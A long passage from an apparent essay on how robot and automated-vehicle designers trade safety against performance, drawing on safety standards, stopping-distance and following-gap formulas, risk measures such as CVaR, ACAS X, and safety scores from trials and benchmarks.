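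In ISO 12100, limiting the speed or mass of moving parts belongs to the first step, while a sensor that detects people and stops the machine belongs to the second. A safety filter that depends on such a sensor seems to belong to the second step too. Read this way, the standard ranks a robot that always moves slowly above one that slows down only when it has to. Most designers of safety filters would choose the opposite order. The word "practicable" leaves room to disagree, since a designer can argue that taking 40 s for a 13 s trip is not practicable.

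The standard ranks function below safety, but it also has much in common with the case against slow robots. Designers must consider whether a protective measure slows production and so tempts users to bypass it. They have not reduced the risk adequately if their measures make the machine harder to use.

The draft revision (ISO, 2025) keeps the four factors in the same order and adds that designers should put their resources into reducing risks instead of trying to estimate them with absolute precision. *ISO/DIS 12100* (2026), a notice from the German standards body DIN, invited comments on a draft until 14 September 2026.

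Both parts of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, have new editions from February 2025. According to the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions, the second part now includes the rules for robots that work beside people, which used to be in a separate document. The first part now has a class for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, and their control systems must meet lighter requirements. The precautions required therefore depend partly on how much harm a robot could do.

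The second part of ISO (2025) does not cover hazards that arise when the public has access to the robot. It protects mostly workers, who are trained and know that the robot is there. Bystanders, who can most plausibly say they never agreed to the risk, need other rules.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 covers anyone in a danger zone, worker or not. It becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to the *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023) by Pilz, which makes safety equipment. Manufacturers must eliminate hazards or, if that is impossible, minimise the risks. A machine must be fit for its function, and people must be able to operate it "without putting persons at risk". ISO 12100 ranks safety above function, but this passage requires both, so a machine fails if it endangers people or can't do its job.

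Two other requirements in the regulation directly affect planners. A machine that learns must not act outside its defined task and assigned movement space. Where people and machines share a space, manufacturers must address both the risk of contact and the psychological stress of working near the machine. An arm that always stops in time may therefore still move too fast if it frightens the person next to it.

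The German commission is the bluntest of all in ranking individual protection above utilitarian considerations. These considerations seem to include journey times, although the commission doesn't say so outright. Elsewhere in the report, it counts "time gains" among the advantages of automated driving "from a purely utilitarian point of view". The commission also suggested ways to protect people without always driving slowly: better sensors and brakes, signals to warn people at risk, and keeping automated cars to roads they can handle.

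### How far an arm must keep from a person

One of the methods in ISO 10218 turns the priority of safety into a distance. Under speed and separation monitoring, a robot arm must be able to stop before a person who walks straight towards it can reach it. Leaving aside some finer corrections, the required distance is

S = v(person) × (t(react) + t(stop)) + v(arm) × t(react) + d(stop) + C

The first term is how far the person walks while the arm reacts and stops. The next two are how far the arm travels while reacting and while braking, and C is an allowance for sensor errors and for reaching hands.

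Take a person walking at 1.6 m/s and an arm moving at 1.0 m/s that needs 0.1 s to react, then 0.4 s and 0.2 m to stop. With an allowance of 0.2 m, the distance is

1.6 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 m

At 0.25 m/s the same arm stops in 0.1 s and just over a centimetre, so the distance falls to

1.6 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.2 ≈ 0.56 m

| Arm speed | Time to stop | Required distance |
|---|---|---|
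| 1.0 m/s | 0.4 s | 1.30 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.2 s | 0.78 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.56 m |
| barely moving | almost none | 0.36 m |

The rule doesn't depend on how likely the person is to walk towards the arm. It applies equally to a fitter who has stood quietly at the next bench for 20 years and a visitor who has tripped. If the fitter's bench is 0.5 m away, the arm can't reach even 0.25 m/s while he is there, and at 0.3 m the arm can't move at all. He and the arm can then work together only under a different rule, such as one that limits the force of any contact.

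Over half of the 1.3 m comes from assuming that the fitter is walking. If he were certain to stand still, 0.5 m would be enough. The other 0.8 m is part of the unavoidable loss, because no sensor can detect what he will do in the next half second.

Some of the delay in real factories is avoidable, however. Suppose an arm has only two speeds, 1.0 and 0.25 m/s, and the fitter is 1 m away. The arm has to use the lower speed, even though the rule permits 0.72 m/s. An arm that adjusts its speed continuously could move almost three times as fast and still obey the rule.

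The guarantee also depends on someone's decision that 1.6 m/s was a fast enough walking speed to plan for. If a person runs at 3 m/s, the arm at full speed needs 2 m of clearance, so someone who runs in from 1.5 m away could reach it before it stops.

### A following distance that a computer can check

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors at Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for driverless cars. They want cars to be agile, but each of their rules is a safety constraint, which is the form required for giving safety strict priority.

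The first rule is not to hit anyone from behind. The smallest safe gap follows from the same reasoning as the cyclist's gap behind a braking car, but allows for the rear car speeding up while it reacts:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − v(front)²/2B

Here v is the car's speed, ρ is its reaction time, a is its acceleration while it reacts, and b is its braking rate after that. The car in front brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

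If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 3 m/s² and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the one in front, the gap is

10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 m

With a reaction time of 0.1 s, the gap falls to 28.5 m. The last column of the table shows how many 4.5 m cars could pass along one lane in an hour if each kept exactly this gap.

| Reaction time | Own braking | Hardest braking in front | Safe gap | Cars per hour |
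|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43.2 m | 1,510 |
| 0.1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 28.5 m | 2,180 |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 23.9 m | 2,540 |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | no limit | 68.2 m | 990 |

Quicker reactions and stronger brakes let more cars through without relaxing the rule. In the last row, the rear car assumes nothing about the car in front, so it must allow for that car stopping instantly. The lane then carries about a third fewer cars than in the first row.

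When the gap becomes too small, the car may go on accelerating for its reaction time, at no more than a. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that this works takes only a few steps:

1. The car starts with a safe gap.
2. At the moment when the gap stops being safe, it is still just long enough for the worst case that the formula allows.
3. The car therefore either regains a safe gap or stops without touching the one in front.
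4. If it stops, it may not set off again until the gap is safe. Either way it is back at step 1.

Repeating the argument extends it to a journey of any length. It also works with any number of other cars, because each sets only an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the car can obey all the limits by obeying the lowest.

Caution can make a robot easier to verify. If a car's safety rules can only slow it down, one rule never requires braking while another requires acceleration. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors considered what would happen if a car also had to speed up a little when another car approached quickly from behind. The rules might then conflict, and engineers would have to analyse all the cars together, which takes far more computation and a different proof.

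*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a further check using KeYmaera X, a program for proving that moving machines obey their safety rules. The check confirmed that cars following the model do not collide in the direction of travel. The method also extends the proof to the Python code generated from the model. A planner that weighed every driver's likely intentions would be much harder to check this way.

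The rule for following cars is too simple to account for whoever is behind, so a car could obey it perfectly and still brake so hard that a cyclist runs into the back of it.

Proofs also seem more important for some robots than for others. In *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems*, a 2014 interview for MIRI, an AI safety institute, the computer scientist Armando Tacchella thought makers might accept some incidents as part of a trade-off for robots with little autonomy or little power to do harm. He doubted that highly autonomous robots would appear at all until someone could show convincingly that they were harmless. This forecast was too optimistic about people's caution, since driverless taxis now work in several cities and have hurt people. It is more plausible as advice, and it sensibly limits the strict priority on safety to robots that are both autonomous and dangerous.

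### The robot that may never move

Taken literally, the rule that safety comes first forbids a robot to do anything. Suppose the corridor robot injures someone once in 1,000 trips at 1.5 m/s and once in ten million at 0.5 m/s, because even at that speed somebody could trip and fall on it. If it stays parked, it injures nobody. A planner that always picks the lowest-risk option, and uses time only to break ties, will leave it parked, because moving at any speed is riskier than staying still.

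Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors give the example of a car surrounded by other cars on a busy motorway. Any of them could swerve into it, and nothing it does can rule that out. The only way to avoid such situations, they write, is "staying in the parking lot". *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) agrees that no car can ensure absolute safety by its own behaviour. It offers only a guarantee that the car will not cause a collision in the next second or two.

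They also reject some precautions that would still let the car drive. For instance, a car that changed lanes only when the gap was so large that nobody else had to adjust their speed would, in most countries, wait a very long time and hold up the traffic behind it. *Vision Zero* (2019), a later paper that applies the same model to systems that help human drivers brake, repeats the demand that safety rules be useful as well as cautious.

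One response is to deny that a parked robot is the safest choice. If the robot doesn't deliver the parcels, somebody may push them down the corridor on a heavy trolley. The German commission compared risks in this way when it wrote that authorities should license automated cars only if the cars can be expected to do less harm than human drivers. This reasoning allows a robot to move when it replaces something more dangerous, but it gives less support to a robot that makes deliveries nobody would otherwise have made.

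The more common solution is to set a required level of safety and let the robot work as fast as it can while meeting it. All the written rules allow this. ISO 12100 requires the greatest "practicable" reduction in risk. If the state of the art does not allow manufacturers to meet the EU regulation's objectives, they must come as close as they can. The German commission accepted technologically unavoidable risks, provided that the overall balance of risks was positive.

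Such qualifications make performance a factor again. The draft revision of ISO 12100 states that every product has some remaining risk, which designers must reduce to a tolerable level. It adds that this is usually the level at which further "technologically, functionally and financially feasible" measures would not significantly reduce the risk. Function and cost come second and fourth in the order of preference, but they also help determine how much safety is enough. An engineer who rejects a slower arm as not functionally feasible has weighed safety against performance, even though safety comes first in the order.

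Strict priority still makes a difference, because it matters who does the weighing and when. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors want regulators to help set the braking and reaction figures in their formula. Once those figures are fixed, a car can't cut 10 m from the gap because it is running late. A delivery company has a reason to persuade itself that hardly anyone uses the door, and a rule set in advance by someone else protects people from that optimism. The drawback is that the rule can't be adjusted for local facts, such as the fitter who never leaves his bench.

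The commission itself wrote that "there is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom" and that such decisions need democratic weighing. It was discussing whether the state may stop people from driving themselves when a machine would drive more safely. A company's delivery schedule is a much weaker claim than a person's freedom to drive, so the remark does little to justify a fast robot. But it does leave the required level of safety to a political process.

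Even a single number in the formula for following distance involves such a choice. Suppose regulators assume that no car brakes harder than 8 m/s², but one brakes at 10 m/s². If the car behind has left only the required 43.2 m and responds as slowly as the rule permits, it will be moving at more than 6 m/s (about 23 km/h) when it hits. Another 5 m would prevent the collision, but every car would have to leave that extra space all the time.

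## The case for weighing safety against performance

Whether an extra 5 m between cars is worthwhile depends on how often drivers brake that hard, how bad the resulting crashes are, and how much road the longer gaps take up. In the earlier example, the lane would carry about 1,370 cars an hour instead of 1,510. On the third view, neither safety nor ordinary performance has absolute priority, so someone should compare these quantities directly, and a robot should give up only as much performance as the harm it avoids justifies.

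### What the delay at the door is worth

The most direct way to compare safety and performance is by expected cost. The planner multiplies the cost of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The costs of delay and injury must be in the same unit, usually money.

Suppose the corridor robot's delays cost £10 an hour and knocking someone down does £20,000 worth of harm on average. Slowing at the door takes 2.7 s, which costs 0.74p. If somebody steps out once in 1,000 trips, slowing prevents £20 worth of harm per trip, so the robot should obviously slow down. It should do so whenever

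(chance that someone steps out) × £20,000 > 0.74p

which means whenever someone steps out more often than once in 2.7 million trips. Crawling along the rest of the corridor costs another 6.7p and, if nobody can appear there, prevents nothing. Weighing therefore leads to the same behaviour as strict priority for safety until the danger becomes extremely rare.

If a small chance of disaster and a certain small loss have the same expected cost, a robot that minimises expected cost treats them as equal, but many people don't. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) doubt that a passenger would be happy to hear that a car doesn't crash on average. They also reject planning for the worst case, because the car would then never leave its garage. They want measures of risk between the two.

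Designers often adjust the cost function until the robot behaves sensibly. Salzman, Hou and Srinivasa (2017), in *Efficient motion planning for problems lacking optimal substructure*, did this for a robot that may cross risky areas but should not linger in them. Each second in safe territory adds 1 to the cost, and an unbroken spell of t seconds in a risky area adds eᵗ − 1. Two separate seconds of exposure therefore add 3.4 and two consecutive seconds add 6.4, so the robot tends to move between safe areas in short dashes. The exponential is only a convenient choice, and another steeply rising function would produce different routes. Majumdar and Pavone warn that such adjustments can become "cost function hacking" and make the robot behave irrationally.

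### Sharing out a risk allowance

A chance constraint limits the probability of failure, and the planner finds the best plan within that limit. The designer therefore doesn't have to assign a numerical penalty to harm. When a plan has many steps, the planner divides the allowed risk among them.

Suppose a robot has ten steps to take and may have at most a 1% chance of hitting anything. Its position error has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. At one step it has to pass a glass cabinet with 0.25 m to spare, and at the other nine it has plenty of room. If it leaves a margin m beside an obstacle, the chance of a collision is

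1 − Φ(m / 0.1)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed error is less than z standard deviations.

| How the planner divides the 1% | Margin at the cabinet | Margin at the other steps | Can it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% for every step | 0.31 m | 0.31 m | no |
| 0.9% for the cabinet, 0.1% shared by the rest | 0.24 m | 0.37 m | yes |

The total risk is at most 1% whether the steps get equal or unequal shares of it, because the chance that at least one step fails can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. With equal shares, the robot has to take another route. If that route is 15 m longer and the robot travels at 1.5 m/s, it loses 10 s for no gain in safety. With unequal shares, the steps allowed less risk need wider margins, but there is room for them, so they don't slow the robot.

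A 1% chance of scratching a cabinet may be acceptable, but a 1% limit on the chance of hitting someone would be useless at the corridor door. Someone steps out there on 0.1% of trips, so a robot that never slowed down would meet the limit. If the company tightened the limit to 0.01%, the robot could still pass at full speed on one trip in ten, chosen at random. This would satisfy the constraint, but it would be hard to justify to a person hit on one of those trips.

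A chance constraint also ignores how bad a failure is. Majumdar and Pavone illustrate this with two plans, each with three possible costs whose probabilities are 40%, 40% and 20%. The costs are 1, 2 and 3 for the first plan, and 1, 1.99 and ten billion for the second. A planner that compares only the lowest cost each plan has at most a 30% chance of exceeding picks the second plan, because 1.99 is less than 2.

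### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of a chosen worst share of outcomes. For the worst 30%, it is about 2.7 for the first of those plans and nearly seven billion for the second, so a planner that uses CVaR avoids the disaster. According to Majumdar and Pavone, international banking regulators switched to CVaR in 2014 from a measure that ignores how large the worst losses are.

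Suppose someone steps out of the corridor door only once in ten million trips. At £10 an hour, the fast trip costs 3.7p in time and the trip that slows at the door costs 4.4p. If α is the share of worst outcomes and p is the chance of a collision, and p is no larger than α, the CVaR of the fast trip is

3.7p + (p/α) × £20,000

with the first "p" standing for pence.

| Measure | Full speed | Slow at the door |
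|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 3.9p | 4.4p |
| CVaR, worst 10% of trips | 5.7p | 4.4p |
| CVaR, worst 1% of trips | 23.7p | 4.4p |
| Worst case | over £20,000 | 4.4p |

The robot should go fast if the designer minimizes expected cost, but slow down under every other measure. CVaR, the average cost over the worst α of trips, equals the expected cost when α is 100% and approaches the worst case as α shrinks towards zero. The designer therefore still has to choose a weight for the injury, by choosing α. Using the worst 1% of trips has the same effect here as counting the injury a hundred times.

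A better reason to use CVaR is that the estimated probabilities may be wrong. Majumdar and Pavone explain that measures of this kind equal the highest expected cost over a set of possible probabilities. With CVaR at 1%, the set allows any outcome to be up to 100 times as likely as the designer estimated. The robot slows at the door because the true chance of someone stepping out might be one in 100,000 trips.

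Majumdar and Pavone propose six axioms that a sensible measure of risk should satisfy, and CVaR satisfies them all. They imagine an agency that requires a robot's owner to put down a deposit to cover the harm the robot might do. One axiom is that if one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit must be at least as large. A popular measure, the average cost plus the variance, violates this axiom. Suppose one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 in four equally likely cases, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same cases. The measure gives 3.75 for the first and 3.44 for the second. A robot using it would choose the second because its costs vary less, even though it never costs less than the first.

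CVaR can give inconsistent results when a robot makes several decisions in a row. A plan can exceed the limit at the start of a trip even though it is certain to meet it one step later, whatever happens in between. Majumdar and Pavone propose applying the measure step by step, working back from the end, but the result no longer has a simple meaning. They also leave open which measure suits a particular robot, and suggest learning it from how people judge risk in the same task.

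### The price of robustness

In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim dealt with plans that depend on many uncertain numbers at once. A worst-case plan must work even if every number turns out as badly as it can. Their method protects fully against any Γ of the n numbers doing so. If the numbers vary independently and symmetrically around their expected values, the chance that the plan fails is at most

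exp(−Γ²/2n)

Suppose a robot visits 100 rooms on one battery charge, and each visit may take up to 2 s longer or shorter than expected. Planning for the worst case means holding back 200 s of battery life. If the robot instead allows for 30 visits to run the full 2 s over (Γ = 30), it holds back 60 s, and the chance that its battery runs out is at most 1.1%. Holding back 105 s, about half the worst-case reserve, reduces that chance to at most one in a million.

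Most of the performance given up for a worst-case guarantee therefore protects against combinations of bad luck that almost never happen. But avoiding that loss depends on delays being independent. A lunchtime crowd or a broken lift may delay dozens of visits on the same day, and then 60 s could be far too little.

### Planners that state the sacrifice

Once a designer has chosen a rule, a planner can calculate how much performance the robot loses by obeying it. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, call this loss the price of morality. They measure it as the largest difference in performance between the best plan overall and the best plan that obeys a moral rule, across all the states the robot could be in. Unavoidable loss is the same difference for an average trip.

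They simulated a car on three journeys through an invented city, with several alternative rules.

| Rule | Price on each journey |
|---|---|
| Never exceed the speed limit | 15%, 15%, 20% |
| Also stay below the limit when there are many pedestrians | 21%, 22%, 28% |
| Keep careless and obstructive driving within a small allowance | 16%, 17%, 24% |
| The same, with three times the allowance | 8%, 7%, 19% |
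| Copy a careful driver who avoids highways and places full of students | 41%, 94%, 30% |

The car without a rule always drives 10 mph over the limit, so much of the measured performance loss comes from not speeding, which few people would count as a sacrifice. The figures are more useful for comparing rules. Someone who wanted the last rule might reconsider on learning that it lowers performance by 94% on one journey, or might drop only the part about highways.

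With the largest allowance, the car sped along the first road on some trips, chosen at random. This is the same odd behaviour as passing the corridor door at full speed on one trip in ten.

Svegliato and colleagues nevertheless oppose putting ethics and travel time into one score, partly because a small change to the weights can greatly change the robot's behaviour. They asked seven experts in planning and robotics to program a car that would never break a strict rule and would break a mild rule at most once on average. When the experts stated the rules as a constraint, every car met them and was as fast as the rules allowed. When they adjusted the car's rewards instead, most of the cars either broke the rules or drove more slowly than necessary, and the work took an average of 45 minutes, compared with 24 for the constraint. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) also represent moral norms as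 ordered constraints in *MoralityGym*.

The sample was only seven people, and they were testing the researchers' own method. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who expects engineers to set weights by hand. It is less of a problem for the idea of weighing safety against performance, because someone still had to decide that one breach of the mild rule was acceptable and two were not. That decision trades safety against travel time, just as a weight does.

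### A fixed slack for side effects

A designer can limit the delay instead of the harm. The planner may give up to a fixed amount of performance, called the slack, to do as little harm as possible. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of someone willing to arrive at most 20% later than the fastest possible time. For the corridor robot, 20% of 13.3 s is 2.7 s, which is just enough to slow down at the door. With a slack of 10%, it could slow down for only 1 m of the 2 m.

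Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, use a slack for harms that the designers did not foresee, such as a robot dirtying a rug as it pushes a box across a room. The robot first learns which actions do damage, for instance from people who correct it. It then works out the smallest slack that would avoid the damage altogether:

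1. Find the best plan for the task, ignoring the damage.
2. Remove every action that does damage and find the best plan again.
3. Take the difference between the two. If no plan is left, no slack is large enough.

In simulations, the extra cost a robot needed to take on to avoid damage was typically within 15% of the cost of the task. If it couldn't avoid damage, because a rug covered the whole floor, the researchers capped the extra cost at 15% and had the robot do as little damage as it could within that limit.

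In *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022), a real household robot had to monitor its surroundings, avoid a certain area and reach a goal, in that order of priority. It incurred a penalty for failing to avoid the area when it had no slack, but it went around the area when it was given some slack on monitoring.

A slack is easy to understand, but it weighs safety against performance crudely because the planner will use all of it for even a tiny benefit. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge this with an example in which a slack of 25% leaves three units of damage and a slack of 50% leaves none. A planner allowed 50% would give up the extra quarter of its performance to remove those three units, whether or not they mattered, while an expected-cost planner would first compare the damage with the lost performance.

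The method also puts the task ahead of avoiding side effects, while safety standards do the opposite. Its designers therefore restrict it to harms that are undesirable but not safety-critical, which includes damage to the rug but not injury to the person behind the door.

People seem willing to make such trades when the harm is mild. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, analysed 180 survey responses about a household robot and 180 about a driverless car. About 77% of respondents would tolerate a robot that splashed the wall while cleaning the floor. For the car, 88% would tolerate a bumpy ride over potholes, but only 57% would tolerate hard braking at stop signs. Respondents answered online about imaginary machines and pictured themselves as the users, so the results are little evidence of what a passer-by would accept.

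The survey also asked about changing the surroundings instead of the robot. About 74% of respondents were willing to lay a protective sheet for the household robot, and about two thirds of those would pay $10 for it. A sheet over the rug removes the conflict between safety and performance, because the robot can take its fastest route without damaging the rug.

Whether such a change is worthwhile depends on how often the robot will benefit. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein suggest lowering the speed limit on a potholed road that few cars use, and filling the potholes on a busy one. In the corridor, a £200 camera that showed the robot what was behind the door would save 0.74p a trip and pay for itself after 27,000 trips, or about 100 hours of continuous work.

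### An aircraft system designed around two costs

Airliners already carry a safety device whose designers weighed false alarms against collisions. TCAS, the older collision avoidance system, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Experts wrote its logic as a large set of rules. Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety* (2025) traces its successor, ACAS X, to early work by the aerospace engineer Mykel Kochenderfer, then at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

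ACAS X's designers assigned a penalty to a collision and much smaller penalties to alerts and changes of instruction. They also modelled how aircraft tend to move. A computer then used dynamic programming, working backwards from the moment when two aircraft would meet, to find the instruction with the lowest expected penalty in every situation. In flight, the system looks up that instruction in a table.

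Suppose two aircraft are on courses that would end in a collision once in 500 encounters if neither pilot reacted. Suppose also that a collision is 10,000 times as bad as an alert.

- *Never alert.* The expected cost is 10,000/500 = 20.
- *Alert at once.* If this prevents every collision, the cost is 1.
- *Wait 10 s.* In 95% of encounters the aircraft have clearly moved apart by then and need no alert. In the other 5% the system alerts, and the late manoeuvre fails once in 1,000 times. The expected cost is 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55.

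The system should wait, which spares the pilots 19 out of 20 alerts. If the designers had given a collision a weight of 50,000, the penalty for waiting would be 2.55 and the system should alert at once. The better choice switches from waiting to alerting at a weight of 19,000.

The F-16's designers put "do not impede" above "avoid collisions", while the designers of ACAS X weighed the two against each other. The ACAS X designers had a similar reason to avoid unnecessary alerts, since pilots who hear too many may stop trusting the system. In its developers' simulations, ACAS X had both a lower risk of collision and fewer alerts than TCAS, so some of TCAS's unnecessary alerts could have been avoided without adding risk. The weights matter once a designer can reduce alerts further only by accepting more risk.

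The method depends heavily on the model of how aircraft move. Stanford HAI reports that Kochenderfer thinks the key to such systems is to model the likelihood of the full range of outcomes. He says that checking such a system often takes billions of simulations, and warns that a coarse model may lead designers to grossly underestimate or overestimate its safety.

### Gross disproportion and the cost of waiting

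British law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable", a test that weighs risk against cost but deliberately favours safety. In a 1949 case about a miner who died when an underground road collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, so a precaution that costs slightly more than the harm it prevents is still compulsory.

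The rule sets no threshold for gross disproportion. If a regulator set it at ten times, the corridor robot would have to slow at the door unless people stepped out on fewer than one in 27 million trips, instead of one in 2.7 million. It still wouldn't have to slow along a stretch where nobody could appear, because slowing there would have no safety benefit.

Weighing safety against performance can also support accepting more risk. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a study for the research institute RAND, compared allowing driverless cars on US roads once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The early start saved more lives in most of the hundreds of possible futures it considered, and in some of them waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths over several decades.

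A 10% improvement in safety can't account for a figure that large. If human drivers kill 40,000 people a year, replacing all of them with cars that are 10% safer would save 4,000 lives a year, or 120,000 over 30 years. The rest has to come from the cars getting better and from people adopting them sooner. The case for an early start is therefore weaker if the cars would improve just as fast in private testing, or if an early disaster would set them back, as the 2023 crash set back Cruise.

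Later work suggests that the public may not accept this trade-off either. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed 499 people and estimated that driverless cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be tolerable. Cars that were 75% safer would be four times as safe, which is only the bottom of that range. An early launch would save few lives if people refused to ride in the cars, though a supporter of weighing could reply that people would think differently if they saw how many deaths the delay might cause.

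The RAND comparison also differs from the corridor because it weighs deaths now against deaths later, which requires no judgment about how much saved time would justify an injury. A delivery company that speeds up its robots does have to make that judgment, and whether it can fairly count its own time against somebody else's injury is a further question.

### When the weights are guesses

The obvious objection is that nobody knows the numbers, so a precise calculation may only make a guess look scientific. The £20,000 and the £10 an hour are invented, and a company that has never seen anyone step out of the door can't tell whether it happens once in a million trips or once in ten million.

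One reply is that any choice of speed already implies a weight for injury against delay. If someone steps out once in 1,000 trips and the robot still passes at full speed, its owner is treating an injury as less bad than 44 minutes of delay, or £7.40. Stating the figure lets other people object to it.

Wrong weights may also do less damage than one would expect. Suppose that people sometimes step out too close for braking to help, and that the harm grows with the square of the robot's speed, reaching £20,000 at 1.5 m/s. If the robot covers the last 2 m at speed v, the expected cost is

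2c/v + pkv²

where c is the cost of a second's delay, p is the chance that someone steps out and k is the harm at 1 m/s. The cost is lowest when

v = (c/pk)^(1/3)

Suppose the true chance is one in a million, but the company may have it wrong by a factor of ten.

| Company's estimate | Speed it chooses | True cost per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 trips | 0.31 m/s | 1.9p |
| Once in a million (correct) | 0.68 m/s | 1.2p |
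| Once in ten million | 1.46 m/s | 2.3p |

Because of the cube root, a tenfold error in estimating the danger or the value of the injury changes the speed by a factor of only about two. Overestimating either one tenfold raises the true cost by 51%, while underestimating it tenfold raises the cost by 86%. A company that doesn't know which way it is wrong should therefore lean towards caution. This is a reason for using CVaR or a rule of gross disproportion, though either will waste some time if the original estimate was right.

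The reply works only for dangers that someone has put into the calculation. If the map leaves out a second door, the planner gives a person coming through it a probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by 100. The best a designer can do is include a rough chance of meeting someone where nobody is supposed to be. On the same figures, crawling along the rest of the corridor costs 6.7p a trip, so it is worth doing if it prevents one £20,000 injury in every 300,000 trips. To be 95% sure that these encounters are rarer than that, the company would need about 900,000 trips without such an encounter, or more than five months of non-stop driving.

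## How much performance safety has cost in trials

A company can run its robot with and without a precaution and find out in a day or two how much the precaution slows it, while learning how rare an accident is may take months of driving. In some trials researchers found no measurable loss, but in others the safe robot earned less than a quarter of the unsafe one's reward. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers chose to measure.

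### Reading the scores

Most trials report a success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes its task. A robot that slams a bottle into a shelf still counts as successful if the bottle ends up in the right place. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore rescored two sets of simulated tasks for eight kinds of violation, such as pressing on furniture with more than 200 newtons (the weight of a 20 kg sack) or shifting a nearby object by more than 5 mm. Vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, controlled the robots. Fifteen of the models succeeded in over 90% of tabletop attempts but committed a violation in 18% to 28% of attempts.

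Safe success is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task without a violation. It equals the success rate minus the share of attempts that succeeded unsafely.

| Model and tasks | Success | Unsafe success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B, tabletop | 69.4% | 10.8% | 58.6% |
| VLA-Adapter, tabletop | 97.6% | 17.0% | 80.6% |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1, kitchen | 43.1% | 20.0% | 23.1% |
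| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, kitchen | 81.9% | 37.7% | 44.2% |

OpenVLA-7B had the fewest unsafe successes of any model in the tabletop trials, largely because it failed so often. In the kitchen trials, the more capable of the two models had almost twice as many successes of each kind, safe and unsafe, as the other.

The score also depends on the rules. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful attempt by every model broke a rule. Fan and her co-authors leave open whether the task can't be done safely or the rule is too strict, like the ban on touching someone's arm while helping them into a jacket.

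A safety filter can even raise a robot's overall success rate while making it worse at ordinary work. Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts, 80 in ordinary conditions and 20 near a hazard. Without a filter, it succeeds in 76 of the ordinary attempts and fails all 20 of the others by crashing. With a filter, it succeeds in only 72 of the ordinary attempts because the filter sometimes intervenes needlessly, but it avoids all 20 crashes and completes 10 of those attempts. Its overall success rate rises from 76% to 82%, even though its success rate in ordinary conditions falls from 95% to 90%.

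The choice of baseline matters just as much. Arora, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Optimality in Robot Path Planning*, compared their Unified Path Planner with A*, the standard method for finding a shortest route on a grid, and with other planners that keep away from obstacles. These are averages for 100 trips across a simulated map with few obstacles:

| Planner | Route length | Smallest gap to an obstacle | Planning time |
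|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 33.45 m | 25 cm | 0.1 s |
| Unified Path Planner | 33.56 m | 42 cm | 0.3 s |
| FS Planner | 33.25 m | 94 cm | 2.9 s |
| SDF-A* | 38.45 m | 277 cm | 5.3 s |

The Unified Path Planner's extra clearance makes its route 0.3% longer than A*'s, while the FS Planner's route is shorter than A*'s. Extra clearance can't shorten the true shortest route, but A* finds only the shortest route that follows the grid, and the FS Planner can probably cut across the grid. Comparing against a weak baseline therefore understates how much safety lengthens the route. In the last row of the table, a much larger clearance lengthens the route by 15%.

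### Learning under a cost limit

When a robot learns its planner by reinforcement learning, the usual way to make it safe is to limit how often it may do something unsafe. The formal version is a constrained Markov decision process. At each step the robot earns a reward r and incurs a cost c, which is typically 1 if it does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Writing E for the average over chance and γ for the discount on later steps, the aim is to

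maximise R = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] while keeping C = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ b

where b is a limit that the designer chooses. The Lagrangian method turns this into a single score with a movable penalty λ:

max over planners [ min over λ ≥ 0 of R − λ(C − b) ]

Training then repeats three steps:

1. Let the robot make some attempts and measure R and C.
2. Adjust the planner to increase R − λC.
3. Raise λ if C is above the limit, and lower it (though never below zero) if C is under the limit.

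The penalty λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each violation. A designer who weighs safety against performance chooses λ and accepts however many violations result. The designer can instead set a limit on violations, and training then adjusts λ to meet it. But the limit applies only to the average, so a robot can meet a limit of 25 violations per attempt by committing none in nine attempts and 250 in the tenth.

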